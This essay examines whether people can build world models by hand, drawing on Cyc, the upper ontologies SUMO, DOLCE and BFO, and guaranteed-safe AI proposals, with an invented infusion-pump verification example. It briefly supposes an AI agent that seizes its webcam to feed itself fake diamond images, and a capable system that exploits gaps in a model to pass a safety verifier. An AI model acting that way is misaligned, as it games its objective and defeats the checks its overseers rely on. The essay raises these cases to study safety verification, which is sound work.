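# What the Cyc project and formal upper ontologies teach about hand-built world models

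## What a hand-built world model is and why AI safety proposals want one

A hand-built world model is a description of some part of the world that people write in logic or mathematics so that a program can draw conclusions from it. The best-known attempt at a general one is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense. Other groups have written upper ontologies, which are formal vocabularies for the most general categories, such as object, process and quality. The main ones are SUMO (the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology), DOLCE (the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering) and the Basic Formal Ontology.

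Most AI researchers abandoned this kind of work once programs that learn from data overtook it, but some AI safety researchers have now returned to it. They want to prove that an AI system will not cause harm, and any proof about a system's effects on the world requires a description of the world. They would also like people to be able to read and check that description. Four decades of work on Cyc and the ontologies should provide evidence about whether people can write one as large as the proofs would need.

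### An invented example: the infusion pump

Imagine an automated pump that drips a painkiller into a patient's vein. A small neural network reads the patient's pulse and breathing and commands a flow rate. Nobody can read the network, but the model of its surroundings needs only three variables:

- w, the patient's weight in kilograms
- c, the concentration of the drug in the bag, in milligrams per millilitre
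- r, the flow rate into the vein, in millilitres per hour

To these the engineers add some axioms, statements that the authors of a model assume without proof. Four will do:

1. The weight w is positive and stays the same throughout the treatment.
2. The concentration c is the same everywhere in the bag and at every moment.
3. The amount of drug that reaches the patient equals c times the volume that has flowed.
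4. When the controller commands a rate u, the real rate r lies somewhere between zero and 1.05 × u.

Axiom 4 is deliberately loose because the engineers do not know exactly how the motor will err. It allows the motor to run up to 5 percent too fast or any amount too slow. This is called over-approximation, which means modelling more behaviours than can really occur, so that whatever holds for all of them also holds for the real ones.

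The safety specification is that in any hour the patient receives at most L milligrams of drug per kilogram of body weight. To meet it, the engineers put a few lines of ordinary code between the network and the motor, which cut any command above 0.95 × L × w / c down to that figure. A verifier, the program that looks for a proof, can now reason as follows:

r ≤ 1.05 × u ≤ 1.05 × 0.95 × L × w / c = 0.9975 × L × w / c

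At most 0.9975 × L × w / c millilitres therefore flow in an hour. Multiplying by c, as axiom 3 allows, gives at most 0.9975 × L × w milligrams, just under the limit of L × w. Axioms 1 and 2 allow w and c to be treated as constants. For a patient of 70 kilograms, a concentration of 1 milligram per millilitre and a limit of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, the patient may receive 7 milligrams an hour. The code caps the command at 6.65 millilitres an hour, so the motor delivers at most 6.98 milligrams. The argument holds whatever the network commands, even if nobody can interpret the network.

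The patient can be harmed despite a valid proof if the model or its inputs are wrong. Suppose a nurse enters the weight of a 20-kilogram child in pounds, as 44. The pump may then deliver up to 4.39 milligrams an hour to a child whose limit is 2. The drug may also settle in the bag, which makes axiom 2 false, or a second pump, for which the model has no variable, may be feeding the same drug into the other arm. A proof checker will catch none of these problems because none of them is a mistake in the proof.

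### Ontologies, assertions and knowledge bases

The vocabulary of such a model, together with the rules for using it, is called an ontology. In the encyclopedia entry *Ontology* (2009), the computer scientist Tom Gruber defined one as a set of primitives for modelling a domain (typically classes, attributes and relationships) along with constraints on their consistent use. An ontology for the hospital ward might have the classes *patient*, *bag* and *pump*, the attribute *weight*, the relationship *feeds*, and the constraints that nothing is both a patient and a pump and that every weight is a positive number.

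Gruber acknowledged the objection that such a definition is very broad, since it covers anything from a plain glossary to a full logical theory. He answered that an ontology is a tool and is defined by its use. The difference is still large for safety proofs, because a glossary has no axioms from which to prove anything.

An assertion is a formal statement in the vocabulary, either a fact ("patient 12 weighs 70 kilograms") or a general rule ("a pump that feeds a patient contains a drug"). A knowledge base is a store of assertions from which a program draws conclusions. The axioms are the assertions that people enter, rather than those a program derives. Gruber compared the constraints of an ontology to the integrity constraints of a database, which every row must satisfy. A constraint on weights will reject an entry of minus 70 kilograms, but it won't catch a nurse who enters 44 for a child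 who weighs 20, because 44 is a valid weight.

An upper ontology provides general categories for more specific vocabularies like the ward's. It classifies the patient as an object, the infusion as a process and the weight as a quality of the patient. The pump's manufacturer, the hospital's records office and the drug regulator each have their own vocabulary. The builders of upper ontologies hope that if all three vocabularies use the same top categories, a program can combine their assertions without confusing an infusion with the bag it came from.

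An ontology specifies what kinds of things exist, but we can't use it alone to predict what happens when the pump speeds up. Axioms 3 and 4 let us do that, and a set of axioms like these is closer to what AI safety researchers mean by a world model.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed-safe AI" to a family of proposals that several of its seventeen authors had been developing separately. In these proposals, a *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, and a *safety specification* states formally which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does not.

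Their formal version uses four objects. A policy π is a rule that picks the system's next action from what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes. The specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result is in a range that society has agreed to permit. The model can over-approximate because m returns a set of distributions. For each command u, the pump model returns every flow from zero to 1.05 × u. For the pump, ψ could return the lowest probability, over everything the model allows, that no hour exceeds the limit. The proof above shows that this probability is 1.

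Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can only establish relations between a system's inputs and its outputs. For the pump, it could prove that no command ever exceeds 6.65 millilitres an hour, but whether that rate is safe depends on what is in the bag. People want guarantees about outcomes, and those are only as good as the model behind them. Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to calculate the effect of model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the pump's axioms fail in one hour out of a thousand, a perfect proof covering the 72 hours of a three-day infusion guarantees safety with a probability of about 93 percent.

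This is why the proposals ask for a model that people can read. David Dalrymple, one of the two lead authors, who posts online as davidad, had made the argument in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). He assumed that very capable AI systems will produce plans too complicated for any team to check. The team might still be able to check the ontology and the specification, because scientific principles and requirements are "vastly simpler than engineering blueprints". A machine could then check the plan against them. Nora Ammann directs a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Her May 2026 thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, argues that as machines take over the search for proofs, what remains to be trusted shrinks to the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people therefore have to audit.

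*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), by an international group of researchers, lists world models with formal guarantees among its priorities but notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

### The ontology identification problem

A program could learn the model from data instead. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and build a symbolic abstraction of it for a verifier to use. The abstraction is needed because a learned model of the infusion might predict the patient's course very well but have no variable for weight, with that information spread across thousands of numbers. The verifier would then have no weight variable to use in checking a specification in milligrams per kilogram. Finding which parts of a model correspond to the things people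 care about is the ontology identification problem.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, states the problem most fully. It imagines a machine with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems exact, since diamond is carbon whose atoms are each bound to four other carbon atoms, but two things can still go wrong. The programmers may know what diamond is but be unable to find it in the machine's model, which the entry calls *unknown representation*. Or they may not know what the world is ultimately made of, so that their definition of diamond doesn't exactly fit anything in it, which the entry calls *unknown substrate*.

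Arbital illustrates the problem of unknown representation with AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs. Its best hypothesis will be some program that predicts, say, the bits arriving from a webcam. The programmers can interpret those bits because they know what a webcam is. The program may also contain an atom-by-atom model of the room, but no general rule exists for finding that model or determining how much diamond is in it. Asking the agent for pictures of diamonds instead would not help, since it could seize the webcam and show itself pictures.

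Suppose the programmers write the vocabulary by hand, so that every hypothesis must describe a universe of classical atoms. Each atom has a type number, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bound to it. The machine can then measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. This removes the problem of unknown representation but not that of unknown substrate, because the real universe runs on nuclear and quantum physics, which none of the machine's hypotheses can describe directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The machine would then try to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer.

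Writing a model by hand removes half of the ontology identification problem. The people who built the pump model chose w and know what they meant by it, so nobody has to look for it. The other half remains even in the pump model. If the drug settles, there is no single concentration for c to refer to, however carefully the symbol was defined. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, uses the name for many problems of differing difficulty, and the two halves do look like different problems. The half that hand-writing removes may also be the more pressing one. According to Arbital, a learning system can be expected to find a more efficient way of representing diamond long before it discovers new physics.

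In December 2022, davidad gave a reason of this kind for his whole approach in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft he has since marked as largely outdated. He thought it much more plausible that a group of people could fully understand an adequate world model than that researchers could extract what a black-box system knows. One commenter summed up the plan as a "herculean effort" by people to build a model with quantum chemistry at the bottom and strawberries and plates at the top. In davidad's own account, AI services would do much of the writing and people would do something more like code review, so the model would be "hand-built" in a slightly loose sense.

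A commenter on the Arbital entry had already called strategies in which "we literally specify a model of the world" an obvious dead end for any real case, and believed that everyone agreed.

### What the record could settle

Engineers can write the pump model by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues point to larger hand-written models used in controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, where the surroundings are known or controllable. They also say that a sufficiently accurate model of human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem may be too difficult to write entirely by hand. Cyc was meant to cover the common sense that people bring to every subject, which is broader still. If it fell short, does that show that people cannot build world models by hand, or only that they cannot build some kinds?

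The comparison with Cyc is imperfect, because a safety model is easier to build in some respects but has less room for error. It can be much smaller, since it needs only as much detail as the specification calls for, and its authors can use a wide band where they are unsure, as axiom 4 does. But Cyc's staff could correct a wrong answer and carry on, whereas a safety proof has to hold up under what the same commenter on davidad's draft described as adversarial pressure from a capable system searching for a plan that passes. If the model leaves out the second pump, a plan that overdoses the patient through that pump will pass.

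There are four competing views of the record. Lenat held that people can write down common sense, and that the work gets easier once enough of it is done. The builders of upper ontologies hold that separate models will fit together if their authors first agree on the most general categories. Some critics hold that hand-coding knowledge of the world cannot work, however much labour goes into it. Researchers in guaranteed-safe AI hold that a proof needs only a model that people can read and audit, and that this model may be narrow and largely written by machines. These views differ on six points: coverage (whether the gaps in a knowledge base close as it grows), correctness (whether anyone can keep a large hand-written theory consistent and true), cost (how much money and time it takes to write and maintain one), grounding (what connects its symbols to things in the world), scope (whether keeping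 to a narrow subject avoids these problems), and authorship (whether having AI systems do the writing changes the outcome).

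## Lenat's case for writing common sense down, and how Cyc was built

Before Cyc, Douglas Lenat built two programs to make discoveries on their own. AM (the Automated Mathematician), his doctoral project of the 1970s, started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising new concepts. One heuristic proposed loosening the definition of any concept that had very few examples. AM rediscovered the prime numbers, among other things, and then ran out of promising tasks. Its successor, Eurisko, could also produce new heuristics. It ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields, but eventually stopped making progress too.

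Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had pioneered expert systems, worked out what had gone wrong. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), they argued that the programs had enough methods but far too little knowledge. They compared them to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees to start a major blaze. New knowledge attaches to what a learner already knows, so a program that starts with a hundred concepts won't get far.

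This diagnosis fits the two programs, but so do others. In 1984 Lenat himself had stressed a different cause. AM's concepts were short programs in Lisp, and a small change to such a program often gives another meaningful piece of mathematics, but a small change to a heuristic usually gives nonsense. If that was the main trouble, Eurisko needed a better notation, and a million extra facts might not have helped.

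### The three hypotheses

Expert systems, which apply a specialist's if-then rules to one narrow task, gave Lenat better evidence. Dendral, which Feigenbaum had helped build, works out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, 42,867,912 arrangements of the atoms are geometrically possible. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut these to 14,715,814, rules for reading a mass spectrum to 1,284,792, and general chemical principles to 1,074,648. Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data then leave only one.

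Lenat and Feigenbaum drew the *Knowledge Principle* from results like this. It states that a program performs a difficult task well "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear", and much less because of clever search. They estimated that for many useful jobs, 50 to 1,000 rules make a program as competent as an ordinary practitioner.

Such a program is brittle, however. A system for diagnosing skin disease might diagnose measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. A factory scheduler may have all the information it needs to assign work to a milling machine, but if someone drills a hole through the machine's base plate, it can't infer that large parts are still fine and small ones will fall through. A person who had never thought about such a hole would see this at once. Lenat and Feigenbaum's *Breadth Hypothesis* is that coping with the unexpected often requires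 falling back on more and more general knowledge, or drawing analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. They said they would have called this a principle too if they had had more evidence for it.

Connecting hundreds of expert systems would not produce a broad one, because each simplifies time, space and belief to suit its own task, and the simplifications clash. But Lenat and Feigenbaum saw no need to make a large knowledge base consistent throughout, and thought it probably impossible. They argued that a broad system needs consistency only within each region of its knowledge, and that if it runs into a contradiction, it should back up a little and carry on. Their example was physics, which had progressed for decades with contradictory wave and particle models of light. In a longer 1991 version of the paper, they called this the *Local Consistency Hypothesis*. A verifier can't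 tolerate contradictions this way, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, including the statement that a dangerous plan is safe.

### Priming the pump

By the 1980s many researchers hoped that programs would soon learn from text, which would spare people from writing the knowledge by hand. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, argued that reading already requires common sense. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," "they" means the police. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, and Lenat held that word statistics would not settle the matter either. A reader has to know something about police and demonstrators. A program therefore needs some common sense before it can gain more by reading. Lenat saw no way around this except to "prime the pump" by writing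 about a million axioms by hand.

Lenat and Feigenbaum planned the work in three stages. In the first, people would enter knowledge by hand, at a roughly constant rate however much the machine already knew. In the second, the machine would learn by reading, which is very slow when it knows little but eventually becomes faster than entry by hand as its knowledge grows. In the third, having absorbed what humanity knows, the machine could learn more only by doing its own research. They expected the first two stages to take about a decade each.

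The plan depended on common sense being a fairly small body of knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum put it at about a million frames (a frame is a record describing one concept) and cited three estimates that agreed. One multiplied the 30,000 articles of a desk encyclopedia by 30 frames each. Another, from a Japanese dictionary project, counted one frame for each of 200,000 words in a few languages. The third came from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who supposed that a person stores four lasting memories an hour for the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood, or 800,000 in all. The agreement is weaker than it looks, since each estimate multiplies something countable by a guess. Lenat and Feigenbaum knew that counts of neurons and synapses gave far larger numbers, but they thought it unclear what those numbers meant and proposed to settle the question by building the system.

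### What the staff wrote

Lenat first ran Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of American companies, and later at his own company, Cycorp. In *CYC* (1997), the philosopher Jack Copeland called the project the most severe test yet of the "physical symbol system hypothesis", the idea that a computer can act intelligently by manipulating symbols that stand for things in the world.

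The name Cyc comes from "encyclopedia", but the staff were less interested in the facts in encyclopedia articles than in what the writers had left out because every reader knows it. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, gave the example of two sentences: Napoleon died on St. Helena, and Wellington was saddened. A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. To make the same inference, a program must be told that people react only to events they are aware of, that to be aware of an event one must be alive and either witness it or hear of it, and that a person lives for one continuous stretch of time. It also needs a reason to conclude that the news would reach Wellington, since nobody would expect him to hear of the death of Napoleon's barber. So the staff added that the doings of famous people become widely known, especially to their rivals. When they asked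 why, they ended up writing an admittedly incomplete and naive tree of human goals, with entries for curiosity and self-importance.

They also tried to state each item as generally as possible. For example, they would generalize "two horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts". They would go no further, because different objects can share an owner or a price. One general rule could replace a huge number of specific assertions. Recording separately that no moose is a mouse, no mouse is an oak, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would take on the order of a hundred million assertions. The staff instead adopted the Linnaean classification and added one rule, which was to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

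### From frames to logic

At first Cyc stored all this in frames, each with a set of named slots. The frame for irrigating, for example, contained entries like these:

```
Irrigating
  basicKindOf:  Transporting
  transportee:  Water
  destination:  Ground
  recipients:   Plants
```

This is easy to read, but a slot relates only one thing to its value. Lenat and colleagues found six meanings even in the plain statement that grebes have small wings. For example, the wings might be small in centimetres, compared with those of other water birds, or compared with the rest of the grebe. In the article, the statement meant that the wings are small for the bird's body, by the standards of water birds. The staff created a separate kind of slot for each meaning.

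Other sentences fitted even less well. Lenat listed some of them: "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things, "Every married person married someone" needs a way to express *every* and *some*, and "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize" contains one statement inside another. By the late 1980s the team had therefore replaced frames with a logical language called CycL. A CycL statement is a list in brackets that begins with a relation or a connecting word, and names that start with a question mark are variables. With the vocabulary slightly simplified, "people love their children" looks like this:

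```
(implies
  (and (isa ?X Person)
       (parent ?X ?Y))
  (loves ?X ?Y))
```

The rule "for any X and Y, if X is a person and X is a parent of Y, then X loves Y" can be written in first-order logic, in which variables stand for things. CycL also has features of higher-order logic, in which variables can stand for relations and a statement can be about another statement. For instance, one can write a single rule that if any relation of a certain type holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. This rule covers *is located in*, *is an ancestor of* and many other relations.

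Events need some care. Suppose that in 1996 someone says, "John gave Mary a book last August." The obvious choice is a relation *gave* with places for the giver, the recipient and the gift, but the date requires a fourth place, and "in Paris" would require a fifth. Cyc's authors instead treat the giving as a thing in its own right, an approach that the philosopher Donald Davidson had proposed in the 1960s:

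```
(thereExists ?G
  (thereExists ?B
    (and (isa ?G Giving)
         (isa ?B Book)
         (giver ?G John)
         (recipient ?G Mary)
         (gift ?G ?B)
         (during ?G August1995))))
```

There was a giving G and a book B, John was the giver in G, and so on. Someone who later learns that it happened in Paris can add a line without changing the rest. Deleting the line that gives the time leaves a weaker statement, that John gave Mary a book at some time, which follows from the original, as it should.

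### A worked derivation

The fullest published example of Cyc's reasoning comes from Lenat's last paper, which he wrote with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, imagined a person who sees their daughter take her first step, and asked whether that person is smiling. If P is the person, D the daughter and E the event, the situation becomes:

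```
(isa P Person)
(daughter P D)
(sees P E)
(action E Walking)
(performer E D)
(not (thereExists ?F
       (and (action ?F Walking)
            (performer ?F D)
            (startsBefore ?F E))))
```

The last statement expresses "first": there is no event F in which D walked and which started before E. The program now assumes the opposite of what it wants to show, namely that P is not smiling, and combines statements until it reaches a contradiction. With six common-sense axioms, the argument runs roughly as follows:

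1. D is P's child, because a daughter is a child.
2. P loves D, because people love their children.
3. P knows that D is walking, because anyone who sees an event knows who is doing what.
4. E is a significant accomplishment, because it is D's first step and first steps are significant accomplishments.
5. E makes P happy, because it makes people happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
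6. P is smiling, because people smile when something makes them happy.

This contradicts the assumption, so the answer is yes, and the chain of steps also serves as the explanation.

The argument, read strictly, has a gap at step 5. P knows that D is walking, but to learn that D has *accomplished* something, P must also know that she has never walked before. A parent just back from a long trip might see the same event and assume she had already been walking. None of the six axioms supplies this missing premise. Human readers fill it in without noticing, and Cyc's staff had to catch omissions of this kind millions of times.

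### Defaults and truth values

Another weakness of the axioms is that none of them is always true. Some people don't love their children, and some happy people don't smile. At first the staff gave each assertion a number to show how certain it was. Lenat reported that this became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up values such as 0.99982 for hundreds of thousands of rules, often just to make one rule override another.

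CycL now has five truth values instead: true without exception, true by default, unknown, false by default, and false without exception. Almost everything in Cyc is true by default, so it holds unless something more specific overrides it. For example, teachers today mostly sit at work, but gym teachers are an exception unless they have a broken leg.

Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each possible answer and compares them. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, Fred is a Spaniard, and most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home. But Fred lives in Vitoria, where most residents are assumed to speak mainly Basque. The second argument is more specific, so Cyc prefers it.

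Lenat and Marcus called such a result "just a strong argument", not a theorem, and wrote that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each of a hundred steps held 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 37 percent of the time. Real chains do better because many of their steps are definitions or arithmetic, and because Cyc also looks for counterarguments. Still, nobody could put a figure on how reliable a particular answer was, because the staff had removed the numbers.

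The infusion-pump model handles uncertainty by making axiom 4 wide enough to cover every motor error its developers thought possible. Cyc's builders instead wrote down the typical case and left the exceptions for later. Their approach is sensible for answering everyday questions, since an axiom wide enough to cover every parent's feelings about every child would give almost no information. It is unsuitable for a safety proof, because accidents tend to happen in the exceptional cases.

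### Microtheories

Some assertions are true in one setting and false in another. For example, you can usually see other people's noses, but not in total darkness, and Jedi exist in *Star Wars* but not in reality. Cyc's staff first tried to strip each assertion of its context and put everything into a single pool. They later divided the knowledge base into microtheories, each of which holds assertions that are true under a shared set of assumptions. In a microtheory for the year 2023, writers don't have to begin every statement with "in the year 2023", and the program reasons faster because it can ignore the rest of the knowledge base.

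Microtheories can inherit from one another. The one for Canadian professional hockey is a special case of those for hockey, Canadian sports, professional sports, the period after 1900 and the real world. When the program moves an assertion from one microtheory to another, it has to add any assumptions that the two don't share, so the claim about noses gains the condition "if there is enough light" in the microtheory for darkness. In 1995 Lenat counted hundreds of long-lived contexts, on subjects such as weddings, camping trips and supermarket shopping. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named ones.

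In practice, the Local Consistency Hypothesis meant that a tool displayed any existing assertions that seemed to contradict a new one when someone entered it. According to Lenat and Marcus, this was usually welcome because it prompted that person to work out which context each assertion belonged to. Doing so requires judgment, because if one of the assertions is false, moving it to another microtheory removes the conflict but leaves the error in the knowledge base.

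### Reasoning fast enough

Ideally, a reasoning program would have an expressive language, answer quickly and be complete, meaning that it finds everything that follows from the statements it stores. Logicians have shown that these aims conflict. First-order logic has complete procedures, but they may run forever on a statement that doesn't follow. No complete procedure exists for full higher-order logic. Most designers restrict the language. A knowledge graph, for example, stores only simple links, such as "Paris is the capital of France", so it can be searched very fast. Lenat instead kept the expressive language and gave up completeness.

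The team separated Cyc's knowledge from its reasoning methods. People write and read assertions in CycL, at what the team calls the *epistemological level*. At the *heuristic level*, the program keeps additional copies of the same knowledge in forms suited to particular kinds of problem, with a specialised reasoning module for each. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover might have to work through dozens of statements that one place lies in another. The module for such relations stores every resulting pair in advance, so it can look up the answer in one step. Other modules solve sets of linear equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc runs the fastest module that can make progress on a problem, then checks all the modules against what remains, and repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time.

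Cyc had 20 of these modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Many began when Cyc solved a customer's problem correctly but too slowly. The staff would show Cyc's chain of reasoning to human experts, ask how they avoided so much work, and turn their explanation into a new module.

The general theorem prover remained as a last resort for any problem that no module could handle. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat wrote that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The team looked further back and found that this had been happening for decades. About ten years before the paper, they "quietly turned the general theorem prover off", and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

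Incompleteness alone is tolerable in a safety proof. If the verifier misses a proof that exists, the engineers lose a safe plan, but nobody gets hurt. Incompleteness is more serious when combined with defaults, because a default conclusion stands until the program finds an exception. If the program doesn't find the exception in time, it gives a wrong answer. For example, a Cyc-like model might run out of time before it reaches the entry about a patient's allergy, and conclude that the patient tolerates the drug because most patients do.

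### The forecasts

Lenat made many predictions over the years, some of them specific enough to check.

| Made in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Lenat and colleagues guessed that the need for new common-sense entries would fall from dozens per encyclopedia article to one for every ten articles, after the first few thousand. | In 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that Cyc's knowledge was still "often not deep and broad enough". |
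| 1987 | Lenat and Feigenbaum expected a useful knowledge base to take a decade and about 200 person-years. | By 2023 the knowledge base had taken four decades and 2,000 person-years. |
| 1990 | The Cyc team was aiming for something like 100 million axioms. | Cyc had tens of millions in 2023. |
| 1995 | Lenat wrote that Cyc was approaching the point where machine reading and learning could take over. | In 2023 staff still checked each axiom by hand before entering it. |
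| 2016 | Lenat described Cyc as essentially done and ready for commercial work. | Seven years later he proposed using language models to make up for its weaknesses. |

Lenat was more cautious about Cyc's chances than about its schedule. He recalled starting the project "knowing we had little chance of success", and the profile *DOUG LENAT* quotes him as saying that anyone offered a 2 to 10 percent chance of dramatically affecting the world should take it. He and Feigenbaum called the evidence for the Knowledge Principle overwhelming, but the evidence that they could finish within the century only suggestive.

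An overrun on cost or time would not have mattered much if the machine had eventually taken over the work, as the hand-written axioms were meant to make possible, but it never did. A defender can say that the knowledge base was still too small, which is hard to refute because nobody knew in advance how large it had to be. But the original argument had a testable premise, that a program can't make sense of sentences like the one about the police without explicit common sense. Researchers later turned such sentences into a standard test, the Winograd schema challenge. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* that programs now do well on it without the explicit common sense it was designed to detect. They also point out that many of the applications Lenat had in mind for Cyc in 1995, including machine translation and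 speech understanding, have advanced a great deal, largely thanks to neural networks, automated agents and knowledge graphs.

So machines did learn to read without anyone first giving them hand-written common sense. This defeats the argument that such knowledge must come first, but not a separate argument for writing knowledge down, which is that people can inspect what they have written.

### Pairing Cyc with language models

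Lenat relied mainly on this second argument in his paper with Marcus, which they finished a month before Lenat died in August 2023. The paper lists sixteen abilities that a trustworthy AI should have. The first is to explain any answer step by step, down to the source of each fact and rule. Some of the paper's evidence against language models is out of date. For example, ChatGPT told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies in the play. Today's models don't make that mistake. But a fluent model may still be unable to show what knowledge an answer rests on, whereas Cyc keeps a complete record of the facts and rules it used.

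They suggested that each system could make up for what the other lacks. Cyc could look for arguments against a language model's claims and flag the doubtful ones. It could also generate training data for the model: millions or billions of statements too obvious for anyone to have written down, such as "people believe cats can breathe." A language model could translate English into CycL, which would speed up the work that had occupied Cyc's staff for decades.

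They had tried the translation with GPT-3, a model from 2020, asking it to write in CycL the question of whether "you" had touched something blue in the capital of France on a certain day in September 2022. The result amazed the Cyc team at first. Then they noticed that it had the date touching the blue object, that several relations had the wrong names or arguments, and that nothing in it stood for "you". Lenat and Marcus still thought that repairing such a draft might be easier for Cyc than starting from the English. Models have improved greatly since then, but the example still shows that a wrong formal statement can look plausible even to people who write the language for a living.

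Lenat and Marcus's best example of the two approaches working together used ordinary statistics rather than a language model. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers could extract correlations between mutations and illnesses from a database of patients' genomes and diseases, but most of the correlations were noise. Cyc took each one and looked for a chain of causes that could explain it. One chain led from a mutation to a nearby gene, then to a protein, and about ten steps later to interference with bone turnover, and so to early osteoporosis. Such chains generally led to further predictions that the researchers could check against the database, for instance that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D. Cyc's defaults did no harm here, because its guesses only had to be worth testing. Lenat and Marcus report no measurements of Cyc combined with a language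 model.

### The 2025 proposal

Researchers have continued to pursue Lenat's idea of a shared store of written knowledge since his death. Chaudhri and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Cyc, drew up a plan for a "knowledge resource" after a workshop of more than 50 researchers at a major AI conference in 2025. It would be a body of curated knowledge that people can examine and verify. Robot planners could use it as a world model, and fact-checking programs could test claims against it.

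The participants blamed Cyc's restrictive licensing for much of its isolation. OpenCyc, the free version, contained only a small fraction of the knowledge base. They agreed overwhelmingly that the new resource should be open-source, and there was strong support for having a nonprofit foundation run it. Instead of one large knowledge base in one language, they propose many modules in different formalisms, which an engineer could install as easily as any other software package. Language models would draft formal statements from documents, and people would review them.

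Other parts of the plan are close to Lenat's. Chaudhri and colleagues want each piece of knowledge to come with its source and the context in which it applies, much as in Cyc. They also want a more expressive language than today's knowledge graphs use.

They acknowledge that there is still no easy way to translate knowledge from one formalism into another, so modules in different languages may not work together. They also acknowledge that existing theories of the most basic concepts can't distinguish the "contains" in "the bottle contains wine" from the one in "the wine contains alcohol". They think much of the best earlier work on such concepts came from a few "ontological prodigies", and that a larger effort would need methods ordinary contributors can follow.

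They would also organise the resource around practical tasks. They observe that SUMO and the Basic Formal Ontology are general resources, and that neither targets a particular user task.

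## The case for a shared top level: SUMO, DOLCE and the Basic Formal Ontology

People who build upper ontologies consider that generality the ontologies' main strength. People who model different subjects, or the same subject for different employers, categorize things differently, so their models don't fit together even if each works well alone. A hospital's stores department might list an infusion as an item with a shelf number, while the infusion pump's manufacturer describes it as a process that starts, runs for six hours and stops. A program that merges the two records may conclude that a six-hour process is stored on a shelf.

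Niles and Pease, in *Origins of The IEEE Standard Upper Ontology*, compared computers to the principalities of medieval Europe, each with its own dialect. Engineers can write a translation between every two vocabularies, which takes n(n − 1)/2 translations for n vocabularies. Translating each vocabulary into a common one takes only n, so 20 vocabularies need 20 translations rather than 190. This saving depends on all 20 groups accepting the same general categories. Several teams tried to develop these categories from about 2000.

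### SUMO

Niles and Pease, in *Towards a Standard Upper Ontology* (2001), described how they built SUMO at Teknowledge, an American software company, from ontologies that others had published. They collected all the suitable ontologies that had no licensing restrictions, including theories of time, holes, boundaries and plans. Then they translated them into SUO-KIF, a mostly first-order logical language that looks much like CycL. By July 2001 SUMO had 654 terms and 2,351 assertions.

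Reconciling the meanings was harder than translating the notation. Some sources built their theory of parts on the relation *part of* and others on *overlaps* or *connected*, but each relation can be defined in terms of the others, so the axioms carried over. Niles and Pease dropped a few concepts, such as computer scientist John Sowa's "Mediating Entity", which is anything that brings two other things into a relationship. They thought it might be philosophically indispensable but couldn't justify it to engineers.

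The most serious conflict was over objects and processes. On the three-dimensional view, an object is completely present at every moment of its existence and a process is not. At noon, for example, the whole heart is present but only part of a heartbeat is. On the four-dimensional view, everything is a "space-time worm", and hearts and heartbeats are opposite ends of a continuum. Niles and Pease chose the three-dimensional view because several theories they wanted to include assumed it.

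SUMO's topmost term, *Entity*, divides into *Physical*, for whatever has a position in space and time, and *Abstract*, for everything else. *Physical* divides into *Object* and *Process*, and nothing can be both. *Abstract* covers sets, propositions, quantities and attributes. A middle layer of everyday concepts comes below these terms, followed by ontologies for particular subjects. *SUMO*, an overview from the TPTP library of test problems for theorem provers, lists the economy, transportation, geography and weapons of mass destruction among these subjects.

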